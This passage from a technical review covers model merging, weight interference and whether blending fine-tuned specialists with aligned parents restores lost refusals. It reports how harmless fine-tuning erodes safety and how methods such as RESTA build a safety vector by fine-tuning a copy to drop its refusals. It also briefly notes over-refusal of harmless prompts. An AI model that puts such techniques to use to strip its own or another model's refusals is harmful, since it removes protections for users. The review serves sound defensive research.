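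Disentanglement was absent in networks with random weights, so it comes from pre-training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that it can also depend on how developers construct the task vectors.

### The cross term

A short calculation shows where interference comes from. Let L be the loss on one task, g its slope at θ₀ and H its curvature matrix there (the Hessian). Each entry of H gives how much the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves. For small changes:

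L(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀ(τ₁ + τ₂) + ½(τ₁ + τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ + τ₂)

Multiplying out the last part gives ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂. The first two terms each involve only one task vector, while the cross term τ₁ᵀHτ₂ appears only when the model has both changes. With more than two task vectors, every pair has a cross term τᵢᵀHτⱼ.

Two task vectors can have a large cross term even if they change entirely different weights. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss on maths is (x − 1)² + (x − 1)y + y². The parent is at (0, 0). Maths training moves it to (1, 0), where the loss is lowest. Training for another task gives the vector (0, 1).

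| Weights | Maths loss |
|---|---|
| Parent (0, 0) | 1 |
| Parent + maths vector (1, 0) | 0 |
| Parent + other vector (0, 1) | 1 |
| Parent + both (1, 1) | 1 |

The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The other vector looks harmless when tested alone, because it leaves the maths loss at 1. But adding it to the maths specialist erases everything the specialist had learned. H has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so the cross term is 1, which equals the lost gain.

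A change can still do damage when the cross term is zero. If the other vector is (0.5, −1), the cross term is 0 and the effects add exactly, but the vector raises the maths loss by 0.75 with or without the maths vector. To leave the maths specialist undamaged, the other vector has to point in a direction where the maths loss is nearly flat.

### A criterion for whole merges

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, built a test for whole merges on the same expansion, but measured from each specialist instead of from the parent. At the bottom of a specialist's loss the slope is zero, so only curvature makes it costly to move away. Let d_k be the merged weights minus the weights of specialist k, and H_k the curvature of task k's loss at that specialist. The interference on task k is:

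Ω_k = d_kᵀH_k d_k

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the merge's extra loss on task k is ½Ω_k. In the table above, d for the merge with both vectors is (0, 1), so Ω is 2 and the extra loss is 1. Moayedikia calls a set of task vectors ε-composable if merging raises no task's loss by more than ε. For quadratic losses, this holds if and only if the largest Ω_k is at most 2ε.

Because of curvature, the angle between two task vectors can be a misleading guide to whether they interfere. Suppose the maths vector is (1, 0) and the maths loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first weight and 10 along the second. Adding another vector that points the same way, (1, 0), raises the maths loss by 0.05, while adding one at right angles, (0, 1), raises it by 5. Moayedikia concludes that near-orthogonal task vectors, which earlier analyses recommended, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge.

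Real losses aren't quadratic, so the general version of the bound has two more terms, one for any slope left at the end of training and one that grows with the cube of the distance. Moayedikia checked the approximation on classifiers with 15 weights, where every quantity can be computed exactly. ½Ω had a median error of 3% after adding a tenth of the other task vector and 22% after adding all of it.

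The same paper proposes training specialists so that they will merge well later. Merge-aware training adds a penalty to the task loss:

J(θ) = L(θ) + (μ/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀS(θ − θ₀)

S is an estimate of the base model's curvature, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The specialist pays for moving in directions where the base model is sensitive, in the hope that other tasks are sensitive in the same directions. Training starts at θ₀, where the penalty is zero, and lowers J from there, so the penalty can never exceed the fall in task loss:

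(θ − θ₀)ᵀS(θ − θ₀) ≤ (2/μ)(L(θ₀) − L(θ))

If no task's curvature exceeds c times S in any direction, this also limits Ω_k to at most a constant multiple of c/μ. A developer can therefore limit this part of the interference without knowing which other specialist models will be merged.

The ceiling leaves out an effect that can be much larger. A penalised specialist stops short of the minimum of its task loss, so the loss still slopes at that point, and merging changes it directly by moving up or down the slope. In the small classifiers, this effect was 5.7 times the loss increase from curvature at μ = 2.9 and more than 200 times at μ = 60. The penalty also helped little in practice, with the best setting lowering the merged model's loss from 0.928 to 0.923. The base model had a loss of 1.234, and joint training on both tasks reached 0.911.

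Moayedikia then tried the criterion on BERT, an older language model, using five pairs of tasks, four merging methods and three random seeds. Predicted interference had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the observed damage. The plain squared distance between the merge and the specialist did better, at 0.39, so for now the criterion is more useful for understanding interference than for predicting it. The curvature estimates came from statistics that the optimiser keeps during training and may be too crude, but the experiment can't distinguish that from a failure of the quadratic approximation. The penalties in the BERT runs changed the squared length of the task vectors by at most 0.5%, which was too little to test merge-aware training.

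### Editing the task vectors: TIES and DARE

The most widely used methods for limiting interference ignore curvature and edit the task vectors entry by entry. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method that removes small changes and then resolves sign conflicts. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives formulas for the method's three steps. In the invented example below, a maths vector and a safety vector start from the same five-weight model, and TIES keeps the three largest entries of each.

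| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths vector | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Safety vector | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Maths, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Safety, trimmed | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | none | + |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

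Trimming sets the small entries to zero. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. For weight 1 the total is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the sign is positive. TIES then averages the entries that have that sign and ignores the rest. Weight 3 gets the average of −0.5 and −0.7, while weight 1 keeps only the maths value. The developer multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the starting model.

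TIES dropped the safety vector's change to weight 1 because the maths change was larger. It chooses between conflicting changes by their size, regardless of what they do. If refusals depended on that weight, TIES would have weakened them to keep a maths change that may hardly matter.

The sign vote in TIES has no effect when a developer merges a specialist with the aligned model it was fine-tuned from. The parent's task vector is zero when measured from the parent itself, so TIES only trims the specialist's. For the vote to have an effect, the developer must measure both models from an earlier common ancestor, such as the model before safety training.

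DARE, which *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced, stands for "drop and rescale". It sets a random share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.6, the maths vector might keep only its third and fifth entries, each multiplied by 2.5:

(0.8, −0.1, −0.5, 0.05, 0.3) → (0, 0, −1.25, 0, 0.75)

Another draw would keep different entries. Each entry is kept with probability 0.4 and, if kept, multiplied by 2.5, so its average over many draws is its original value. The developer thins each task vector this way and then combines them by another method, such as addition or TIES. When the probability of dropping an entry is p = 0.9, two vectors both keep a given entry only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely overlap.

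According to *Mixup Model Merge* (2025), DARE can remove up to 99% of the changes with little effect on performance, particularly in large models, but it adds noise. If p is the fraction of changes removed, the standard deviation of an entry after DARE is √(p/(1 − p)) times the entry's original size, which is 3 times at p = 0.9 and about 10 times at p = 0.99. The method relies on this noise averaging out over many weights.

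On current language models, neither method does much better than plain addition. Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, merged specialist models for code, maths and multilingual tasks. The scores below are averages, scaled so that the separate specialists score 100.

| Base model | Plain addition | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 69.6 | 69.2 | 68.9 |
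| Llama 8B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 9B | 92.0 | 91.1 | 91.2 |

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, plain addition was the only reliable method, but it generally improved the average score by less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues think the problem comes from treating entries one at a time. They instead look for directions, which are patterns of change across many weights, and separate the directions that all the task vectors use from those that one or two tasks dominate. They merge the shared directions with an existing method, then add the rest back at a chosen strength. This improved 42 of 44 combinations of model and method, including TIES on Gemma 9B, which rose from 91.1 to 95.3.

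All of these methods look only at what fine-tuning changed, but a task can also depend on weights that fine-tuning left alone. In *PACT*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched an image model for weights that mattered a lot to one specialist's accuracy, that its fine-tuning had hardly changed, and that a second specialist's fine-tuning had changed heavily. Under 2% of all weights fit this description. For a specialist in recognising cars, accuracy stayed near 86.5% when these weights were reset to their pre-trained values. Adding 30 times the second specialist's vector to them cut accuracy to 5%, whereas the same push on randomly chosen weights left it at 71%.

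An ordinary merge changes these weights much less. When Shi and colleagues restored them in ordinary merges, the accuracies they highlight rose by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. The mechanism could still matter for refusals. If a parent model's refusals depend on weights that safety training barely changed, comparing task vectors won't reveal the damage when a specialist model's changes overwrite those weights.

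### Some tasks merge badly whatever the method

The choice of tasks may matter more than the merging method. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of eight language-understanding tasks. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model, using five methods. When they merged the Qwen2.5-7B versions by plain averaging, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on sentiment classification, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. With the other four methods, WNLI accuracy was between 17% and 44%.

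In their analysis, differences between tasks were highly significant, but differences between methods weren't. That somewhat understates how much the method matters, since DARE lost an average of 63% of the specialists' accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 17% to 26% for the other methods.

WNLI has only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A merged model that had merely forgotten the task should score near that. A score of 20% suggests the model was systematically reversing the answers or giving them in a form the scorer didn't accept, probably because of what it had learned from the other tasks.

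Cao, Ran and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and looked for measures that predicted the damage. None of the four measures of conflict between the task vectors, which included cosine similarity and the share of entries with opposite signs, correlated significantly with the damage under any of the five methods. The distance between the two models' hidden states (their internal activity on the same inputs) correlated significantly with it under every method except DARE.

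If two specialists' hidden states for an input are a distance Δ apart, then by the triangle inequality any merged model's hidden state must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them. Cao, Ran and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the best weighted average has to be from any specialist. The proof of this upper limit assumes that hidden states move in a straight line when the weights do, which low loss along the path doesn't guarantee. A shift in hidden states also doesn't always change the model's answer.

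Choosing tasks by hidden-state distance helped in one test. Replacing the worst task in a group of eight with a more compatible one reduced the largest loss from 71% to between 18% and 19%. This helps someone who can choose what to merge, but a developer repairing a particular specialist model can't swap it for an easier one.

Weight measures are sometimes useful. For image models, *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) combined 28 measures of a pair of models, some computed from weights and some from behaviour. The combination predicted merge quality on unseen tasks with correlations of 0.45 to 0.70. Measures based on gradients, which describe how each task would push the weights, were the most consistent.

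### The same merge can look clean or damaged

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) is the most directly relevant of these studies because it includes a safety adapter. They trained LoRA adapters for maths, code, general instructions and safe replies, and checked whether the effects of two adapters on the next word simply add up.

The additive prediction for each word is the product of the two adapters' probabilities divided by the base model's probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of all words sum to 100%. Suppose the base model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" or "Sorry", at 50% each. With the code adapter alone, "Sure" rises to 80%, and with the safety adapter alone, it falls to 20%. Before rescaling, the prediction for "Sure" is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.32. The prediction for "Sorry" is also 0.32, so each word has 50% after rescaling. Zhu and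 colleagues measured how far the real merged model was from such predictions, as a share of the merged model's distance from the base model.

Additivity isn't enough for safety. With the invented numbers, a merge that matched the prediction exactly would have no interaction, but it would begin to comply with half of the harmful requests.

With all vectors scaled to the same length, the interaction on code prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 8.5% for code with safety and 2.5% for code with maths. This 6.0-point gap widened to 7.6 points on general instructions and shrank to 0.1 on maths prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was about 10 points on code prompts and general instructions. A developer who tested the code and safety merge only on maths would conclude that the adapters hardly affect each other. The study's 12 pairs don't include maths with safety, the combination that matters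 most to someone repairing a model specialised in maths.

The format of the prompt mattered just as much. On 60 public code prompts in their raw form, the gap was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the adapters, the gap fell to 0.3. In a chat template not used in that training, it was 12.5, although the researchers had predicted that this template would also hide the gap. They attribute the drop to 0.3 to how they calculate the ratio. The training template makes each adapter move the model much further from the base, so the interaction remains but becomes a small share of a large total.

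The measure covers only the first word of the reply, and an interaction isn't necessarily harmful. Running the generated code gave results too noisy to show whether the merges were damaged. But the finding is still a reason to run safety tests with plain prompts and other formats, even when a merge passes in the template used in its training.

### Conflicting answers break merges

Specialist models can differ in how far apart their weights have moved or in how they have learned to answer the same question, and these differences are easy to confuse. Gilestro calls a learned way of answering a class of questions a convention, and ran experiments that varied the conflict between conventions separately from the distance between weights.

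The simplest experiment used pairs of small image classifiers trained from a common base. In some pairs, the two networks learned different labels for the same images. As the share of relabelled classes rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%, and reordering the neurons before averaging the weights didn't help. In other pairs, each network trained on classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the base had trained. Each network alone scored about 50% because it had forgotten the other's classes, but the network made by averaging their weights scored 95.5%, however long the two had trained separately.

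Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro trained two specialists to sort lists, one in ascending and one in descending order, when the request didn't give a direction. With the conflict at its strongest, each specialist scored 0.23 to 0.25 on the conflicting function, while the merges scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. For two specialists trained on unrelated tasks, extending training from 1 pass over the data to 12 raised the merge's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.95, even though the longer training moved their weights farther.

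Gilestro next tried to predict how much damage merging would do to each of 39 pairs of specialists. Damage is how far the merged model falls short of giving each task to the specialist trained for it. The best kind of predictor was how often the two specialists gave different answers to the same questions, which had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.45 with the damage. The correlation was still 0.35 to 0.40 when Gilestro predicted the damage in each training condition from the other conditions. Counting only the disagreements where both models were confident raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.46.

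Cosine similarity between the weight changes had looked even better at first, with a correlation of 0.60. But in those early pairs, specialists that shared training prompts also gave conflicting answers to them. Shared prompts make weight changes more alike, so a high cosine was a sign of shared prompts. After Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts and agreed on the answers, the correlation fell to 0.03. The model kinship measure of Hu and colleagues uses the same cosine, so it may have the same weakness.

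With 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors aren't statistically significant. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in damage unexplained. The evidence that conflict contributes to damage is stronger than the correlation alone suggests, because the classifier and sorting experiments deliberately changed conflict.

In a longer experiment, Gilestro followed three lines of models, all derived from Qwen2.5-1.5B, over six generations and compared several rules for merging. In each generation, each line learned one new skill and practised its old ones.

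| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a contemporary from another line | 0.27 |

Forced merging with contemporaries kept pace for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging with an ancestor did better in every run, though still much worse than not merging. Gilestro attributes the advantage over contemporaries to shared conventions, because an ancestor lacks its descendant's latest skills but hasn't learned anything in a different way.

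Conflict doesn't fully explain the collapse. Two of the six tasks had clashing answer formats ("yes/no" and "1/2"), and Gilestro varied when the lines learned them. Lines that didn't learn these tasks until generations 5 and 6 had already begun to collapse in generation 4. Gilestro concludes that conflict determines how large the error is in each merge, while something that grows over the generations determines when the errors can no longer be repaired. This could be the adapters' age or the number of skills they hold, since the two always rose together.

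Routing, an alternative to averaging, avoids interference altogether by keeping every specialist intact and sending each question to the one trained for it. On hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, routing scored 0.50, while the average of the specialists scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist. In a different model with 1.7 billion parameters, routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17. On easy tasks the larger model did equally well with either method, because the base model could nearly do them already and averaging had little added skill to dilute. Routing requires storing several models or adapters and deciding which one should answer each question, which is a safety judgement when a request is both medical and harmful.

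### Refusal as a convention

Gilestro didn't test refusals, so applying these results to safety is an inference. "Refuse" and "comply" are two conventions for the same request, like ascending and descending order for the same list. If the aligned parent refuses to explain how to rob a bank and the specialist explains it, no single model can agree with both. The developer always wants the aligned parent's answer, but averaging the weights doesn't favour the safer answer. The sorting merges did worse than both of their parents, so we can't assume that a merge of conflicting models will fall somewhere between them.

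Mathematical skill and refusal needn't conflict in this way. The parent and a maths specialist both try to answer a question about fractions, but the specialist is right more often. Learning fractions doesn't require changing the answer to the question about the bank. A merge of the two should therefore have a better chance of keeping both the skill and the refusals than a merge involving a specialist in medicine or computer security, where the parent refuses some of the requests that call on the specialist's skill.

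Gilestro's disagreement test would be more informative here if it counted disagreements separately for harmful requests, ordinary task questions and harmless questions that sound alarming. A parent and a specialist that has lost its refusals will disagree on harmful requests by definition, so a single overall count would flag every specialist worth repairing. On task questions, Gilestro's confidence-weighted count would also help because it sets aside cases where the parent is merely unsure.

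The result for ancestors only partly applies here. An aligned parent is its specialist's ancestor, and the two probably still share most conventions, but they no longer share the convention for handling harmful requests, which the merge is meant to restore.

Two sets of weight changes might still damage each other even if they agree on every shared question, because maths and refusals can depend on the same weights without giving conflicting answers. In the two-weight example, a vector that looked harmless alone erased the maths gain. No measure of entanglement is available yet, so a developer has to merge the models and test both maths and refusals.

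## Does blending a specialist with its aligned parent restore safety and keep the skill?

A linear merge with the aligned parent, θ_merged = θ_parent + λτ, shrinks all of the specialist's weight changes τ by the same factor λ. It can therefore separate safety from skill only if the two respond differently to λ.

### Two response curves

Let s(λ) be the share of the specialist's skill gain that the merge has at a given λ, and h(λ) the share of the specialist's safety loss that it still has. Both are 0 at the parent and 1 at the specialist. Skill retention is then s(λ) and safety recovery is 1 − h(λ), so:

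retention + recovery = 1 + s(λ) − h(λ)

If skill and harm both respond linearly, then s(λ) = h(λ) = λ, and the sum s(λ) + (1 − h(λ)) is 1 at every λ, no better than picking one of the two models by coin toss. Any two identical curves give the same result, whatever their shape. The sum exceeds 1 only where the skill curve lies above the harm curve.

The table below uses two invented curves, s = 1 − (1 − λ)² for skill and h = λ³ for harm. As λ increases, most of the gain in skill comes at low values and most of the increase in harm comes at high values.

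| λ | Skill retention | Safety recovery | Sum | Sum if the curves are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these curves, a half-and-half blend keeps three quarters of the skill and recovers seven eighths of the safety. If harm appeared early and skill late as the specialist's share grew, the same blend would retain well under half of each.

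Curves like these can arise even if the model's internals respond linearly, because a model has to choose one word or another. Suppose the parent's internal score for "Sorry" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request is 6 points higher than for "Sure", and the specialist's is 2 points lower. If λ is the specialist's weight in the merge, the merge scores "Sorry" above "Sure" by 6 − 8λ, so it refuses until λ reaches 0.75. On a maths problem, the parent might score the right answer 1 point below a wrong one, and the specialist might score it 3 points above. The merge's gap is then −1 + 4λ, so it answers correctly once λ passes 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the merge refuses the harmful request and solves the maths problem.

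In this example the blend works because the parent refused firmly and the specialist complied only weakly. If the parent favoured "Sorry" by 1 point and the specialist favoured "Sure" by 9, the merge would start to comply at λ = 0.1, well below the value at which it could do the maths.

### The shape of the curves near an aligned model

Some measurements suggest that small changes to an aligned model's weights barely affect how often it refuses harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, step by step in random directions. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Refusals hardly changed near the original weights but collapsed almost at once beyond a certain distance, while general ability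 declined gradually from the start. They call the flat region a safety basin and found that it was wider in larger models.

If the parent sits in a basin, a merge close enough to it would keep all of the parent's refusals while gaining some skill. But the task vector isn't a random direction, and refusals could survive a large random change to the weights yet collapse after a small change in the direction that fine-tuning takes. This is because a random change hardly moves the model along any particular direction. In a space with n dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)), which is roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion weights.

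Fine-tuning does seem to find such directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) compares the published evidence with what random updates would do, and cites experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five steps of training on ordinary instruction data. It adds that the damage depends strongly on the task and that similarity between datasets predicts it poorly. The width of the basin in random directions is therefore little guide to a good λ. However, an early collapse in training doesn't prove that safety will collapse early as λ changes, because training follows a curved path through weight space and a merge follows a straight line.

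### Blends of specialists and aligned models

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models from three families on four tasks, using LoRA adapters and three random seeds, then merged each specialist with the model it came from. They chose λ on validation data and measured attack success rates on HEx-PHI and on AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions. Merging reduced the loss of safety while task performance improved. It also needed no safety training data, which developers seldom release.

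In the experiments, blending was a practical repair under fairly mild conditions. The largest models had 9 billion parameters, and all the fine-tuning data was harmless, so blending might work differently on a specialist trained to answer harmful requests. The requests were direct, without jailbreaks, and a single classifier judged the answers. A blend should not count as a success just because it is better at the task than the parent and safer than the specialist. If both scores changed linearly with λ, every blend with λ between 0 and 1 would meet that standard, but its two scores would still add up to 1.

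A smaller experiment gives an idea of the curves. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) used a medical and a financial specialist that other researchers had trained from Llama-3-8B, Meta's pre-trained model. For safety, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained version. The aligned model is thus a sibling of the specialists, since all three were trained from Llama-3-8B.

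The 2024 preprint of the paper includes blends with 30% and 70% of the specialist, made with spherical interpolation (Slerp), which follows an arc rather than a straight line between two sets of weights. The medical score averages five tests, and the safety score is the share of safe answers to human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

| λ | Medical score | Safe answers | Skill retention | Safety recovery |
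|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aligned model) | 58.07% | 98.78% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 61.67% | 88.52% | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 62.14% | 79.42% | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 1 (specialist) | 61.37% | 29.74% | 1 | 0 |

A blend can keep the medical skill and most of the safety here. With 30% of the specialist, the merge has all of the medical gain and 15% of the safety loss. With 70%, it has 28% of the loss, and the remaining 72% comes between there and the full specialist. The skill scores are less certain than the safety scores because the specialist's whole advantage was only 3.3 points.

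The two finance blends did less well, with retention of 0.96 and 0.66 and recovery of only about 0.5 in both. These figures may be wrong, because the preprint gives two different safety scores for another financial blend. If they are right, the same aligned model and method gave a much worse trade-off in finance.

### Adding a safety vector

A developer can also keep the specialist's change at full size, rather than shrinking it, and add a second change that restores refusals. The resulting model can then lie off the line between parent and specialist. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed an early method of this kind, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*.

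RESTA needs a vector that represents safety and little else. Subtracting a pre-trained model from its aligned version won't do, because alignment training also teaches the model to be helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead took the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and trained a copy of it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The copy lost its refusals but presumably kept most of its other abilities. The safety vector is the difference between the two:

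δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

They then added a fraction γ of it to each specialist:

θ_repaired = θ_specialist + γδ_safe

The method assumes that harmless fine-tuning makes a useful change and also moves the model some distance c backwards along δ_safe. The repair moves it forward by γ, leaving it c − γ short, so γ = c would restore the lost safety exactly and leave the skill untouched. This full separation requires all of the harm to lie in one direction that the skill doesn't use.

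Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ten specialists, fine-tuned on instructions in three languages, on code and on maths, once with LoRA and once in full. They used γ = 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions, of which the original Llama-2 answered 2.18% harmfully. The LoRA maths specialist, for example, answered 31.07% harmfully before the repair and 10.46% after it, so safety recovery was (31.07 − 10.46) / (31.07 − 2.18) = 0.71. Its maths score rose from 22.74% to 26.38% in fine-tuning and didn't change in the repair, so skill retention was 1. The same calculation for all ten gives:

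| Fine-tuning data | LoRA: skill retention | LoRA: safety recovery | Full: skill retention | Full: safety recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Hindi instructions | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| English instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Every pair of safety-recovery and skill-retention figures adds up to more than 1, and the fully fine-tuned maths model recovered all of its safety without losing any maths skill. Some of the retention figures are based on only a few problems. The LoRA code specialist solved 26 of 164 programming problems, compared with 19 for the parent and 24 after the repair, so its retention of 0.71 means it kept five of the seven problems it had gained over the parent.

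A larger γ would probably have helped the LoRA models. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a Chinese specialist, its skill stayed close to the original level until γ = 1, while its safety rose to Llama-2's level. Again, one trait changed little while the other changed a lot, but here the weights moved in a direction chosen for that purpose.

The 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from the 550 in the main test, which could have inflated the results. However, on three other sets of harmful questions, average recovery for the LoRA models was between 0.69 and 0.85, above the 0.65 on the main set. Translating the questions lowered recovery for the Chinese and English LoRA specialists, from 0.63 in English to 0.60 in Vietnamese and 0.44 in Chinese. A safety vector made from English examples therefore seems to carry over to other languages, but not completely.

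These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. Bhardwaj and colleagues also didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests. A vector that makes a model refuse more harmful requests could easily make it refuse more harmless ones too, and Llama-2's chat models already refused many harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Adding a domain vector to an aligned model

Thakkar and colleagues' own method, MergeAlign, needs no deliberately harmful copy. It starts from the pre-trained model θ and adds both the specialist's domain vector τ_d and the aligned model's alignment vector τ_a:

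θ_merged = θ + τ_d + τ_a

Since θ + τ_a is the aligned model, this adds the full domain training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with neither change scaled down. The merge will have both traits if the two changes don't interfere, regardless of how each trait varies along a line between the models. Giving either vector a weight below 1 made the results worse.

| | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Domain score: aligned model | 58.07% | 70.84% |
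| Domain score: specialist | 61.37% | 74.47% |
| Domain score: merge | 61.33% | 74.07% |
| Safe answers: aligned model | 98.78% | 98.78% |
| Safe answers: specialist | 29.74% | 52.95% |
| Safe answers: merge | 98.33% | 97.87% |
| Skill retention | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Safety recovery | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On these averages, MergeAlign comes close to fully separating safety from task skills. A second safety test, which used about 3,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and a different judge, supports this. Both merges gave safe answers slightly more often than the aligned model did.

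Skill retention looks worse on the individual tests. The specialists beat the aligned model on eight of the ten, and the merge kept much more of the gain on some of those eight than on others.

| Test | Aligned model | Specialist | Merge | Skill retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 63.50% | 68.90% | 66.40% | 0.54 |
| RCT (medicine) | 70.05% | 73.50% | 70.70% | 0.19 |
| ChemProt (medicine) | 43.20% | 47.20% | 48.00% | 1.20 |
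| MQP (medicine) | 74.27% | 79.34% | 83.93% | 1.91 |
| FiQA (finance) | 79.14% | 81.70% | 83.19% | 1.58 |
| Headline (finance) | 84.31% | 87.12% | 87.08% | 0.99 |
| ConvFinQA (finance) | 61.87% | 74.42% | 67.58% | 0.45 |
| NER (finance) | 57.85% | 63.56% | 58.19% | 0.06 |

The specialist's largest gain was on ConvFinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, and the merge lost more than half of it. Average retention is high because the merge beat both models on a few other tests. Without the test in each field where the merge most outscored the specialist, retention falls from 0.99 to 0.58 in medicine and from 0.89 to 0.54 in finance. With safety recovery near 1, that is still much better than choosing between the two models at random. But the merge lost some of the specialist's skill and improved on other tests, perhaps because the aligned model understands instructions better.

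Thakkar and colleagues also trained the specialists for safety directly, using ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training all of the medical specialist's weights this way gave 89.55% safe answers on BeaverTails and lowered its medical score to 58.58%. The merge gave 99.67% safe answers and had a medical score of 61.33%. The comparison somewhat favours merging, because the safety training used a public dataset while the merge benefited from Meta's own alignment work, but it is realistic for a developer who can download an aligned sibling model.

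Merging made the Qwen2.5 code specialist safer and left it almost as good at programming, but it made the maths specialist less safe and worse at maths. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends on weights that are very sensitive to change. Dropping half of the entries with DARE improved both scores, but not enough to fix the maths merge.

This failure suggests that maths and refusals can damage each other when merged, even though they rarely call for different answers to the same question, which was the reason to expect them to merge easily. RESTA did not have this problem with maths, but its specialists were trained only on a modest set of school-level word problems, whereas Qwen2.5-Math was trained much more extensively. The amount of training behind a skill may matter more than its subject, though neither experiment tested this.

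### Newer repairs without retraining

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple sum with a learned translation that turns an unsafe adapter's weights into a safer version in one pass. Across eight professional fields and models of up to 72 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 70% to 13%. That is a safety recovery of at least 0.81 (57/70), the value if the parents never answered a harmful request. The repaired adapters kept 88% of their knowledge by the researchers' measure. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public model hub and under automated jailbreak attacks, a harder test than the earlier methods faced.

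*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which writes the aligned parent's refusal direction into the specialist's weights. A refusal direction is a pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse. SPECTRA substantially improved safety in several specialists while preserving their skills. The parent's refusal direction still worked in models fine-tuned from that parent, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that specialists still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even when they comply with both. Other methods, such as SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA, repair only selected layers.

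### Blending towards a model without safety training

The reverse experiment shows how quickly a blend can lose safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed aligned models with their own pre-trained versions, which had no safety training, to try to undo the overconfidence that alignment training tends to cause. They measured calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

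By that standard the blend succeeded. For Gemma-3-12B, Google's open model, an even mix scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 39.8% for the aligned model and 42.4% for the pre-trained one. The calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.27.

They also ran the ToxiGen safety benchmark at every mixing weight. The table gives the pre-trained model's share of each blend, so 0% is the aligned model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length.

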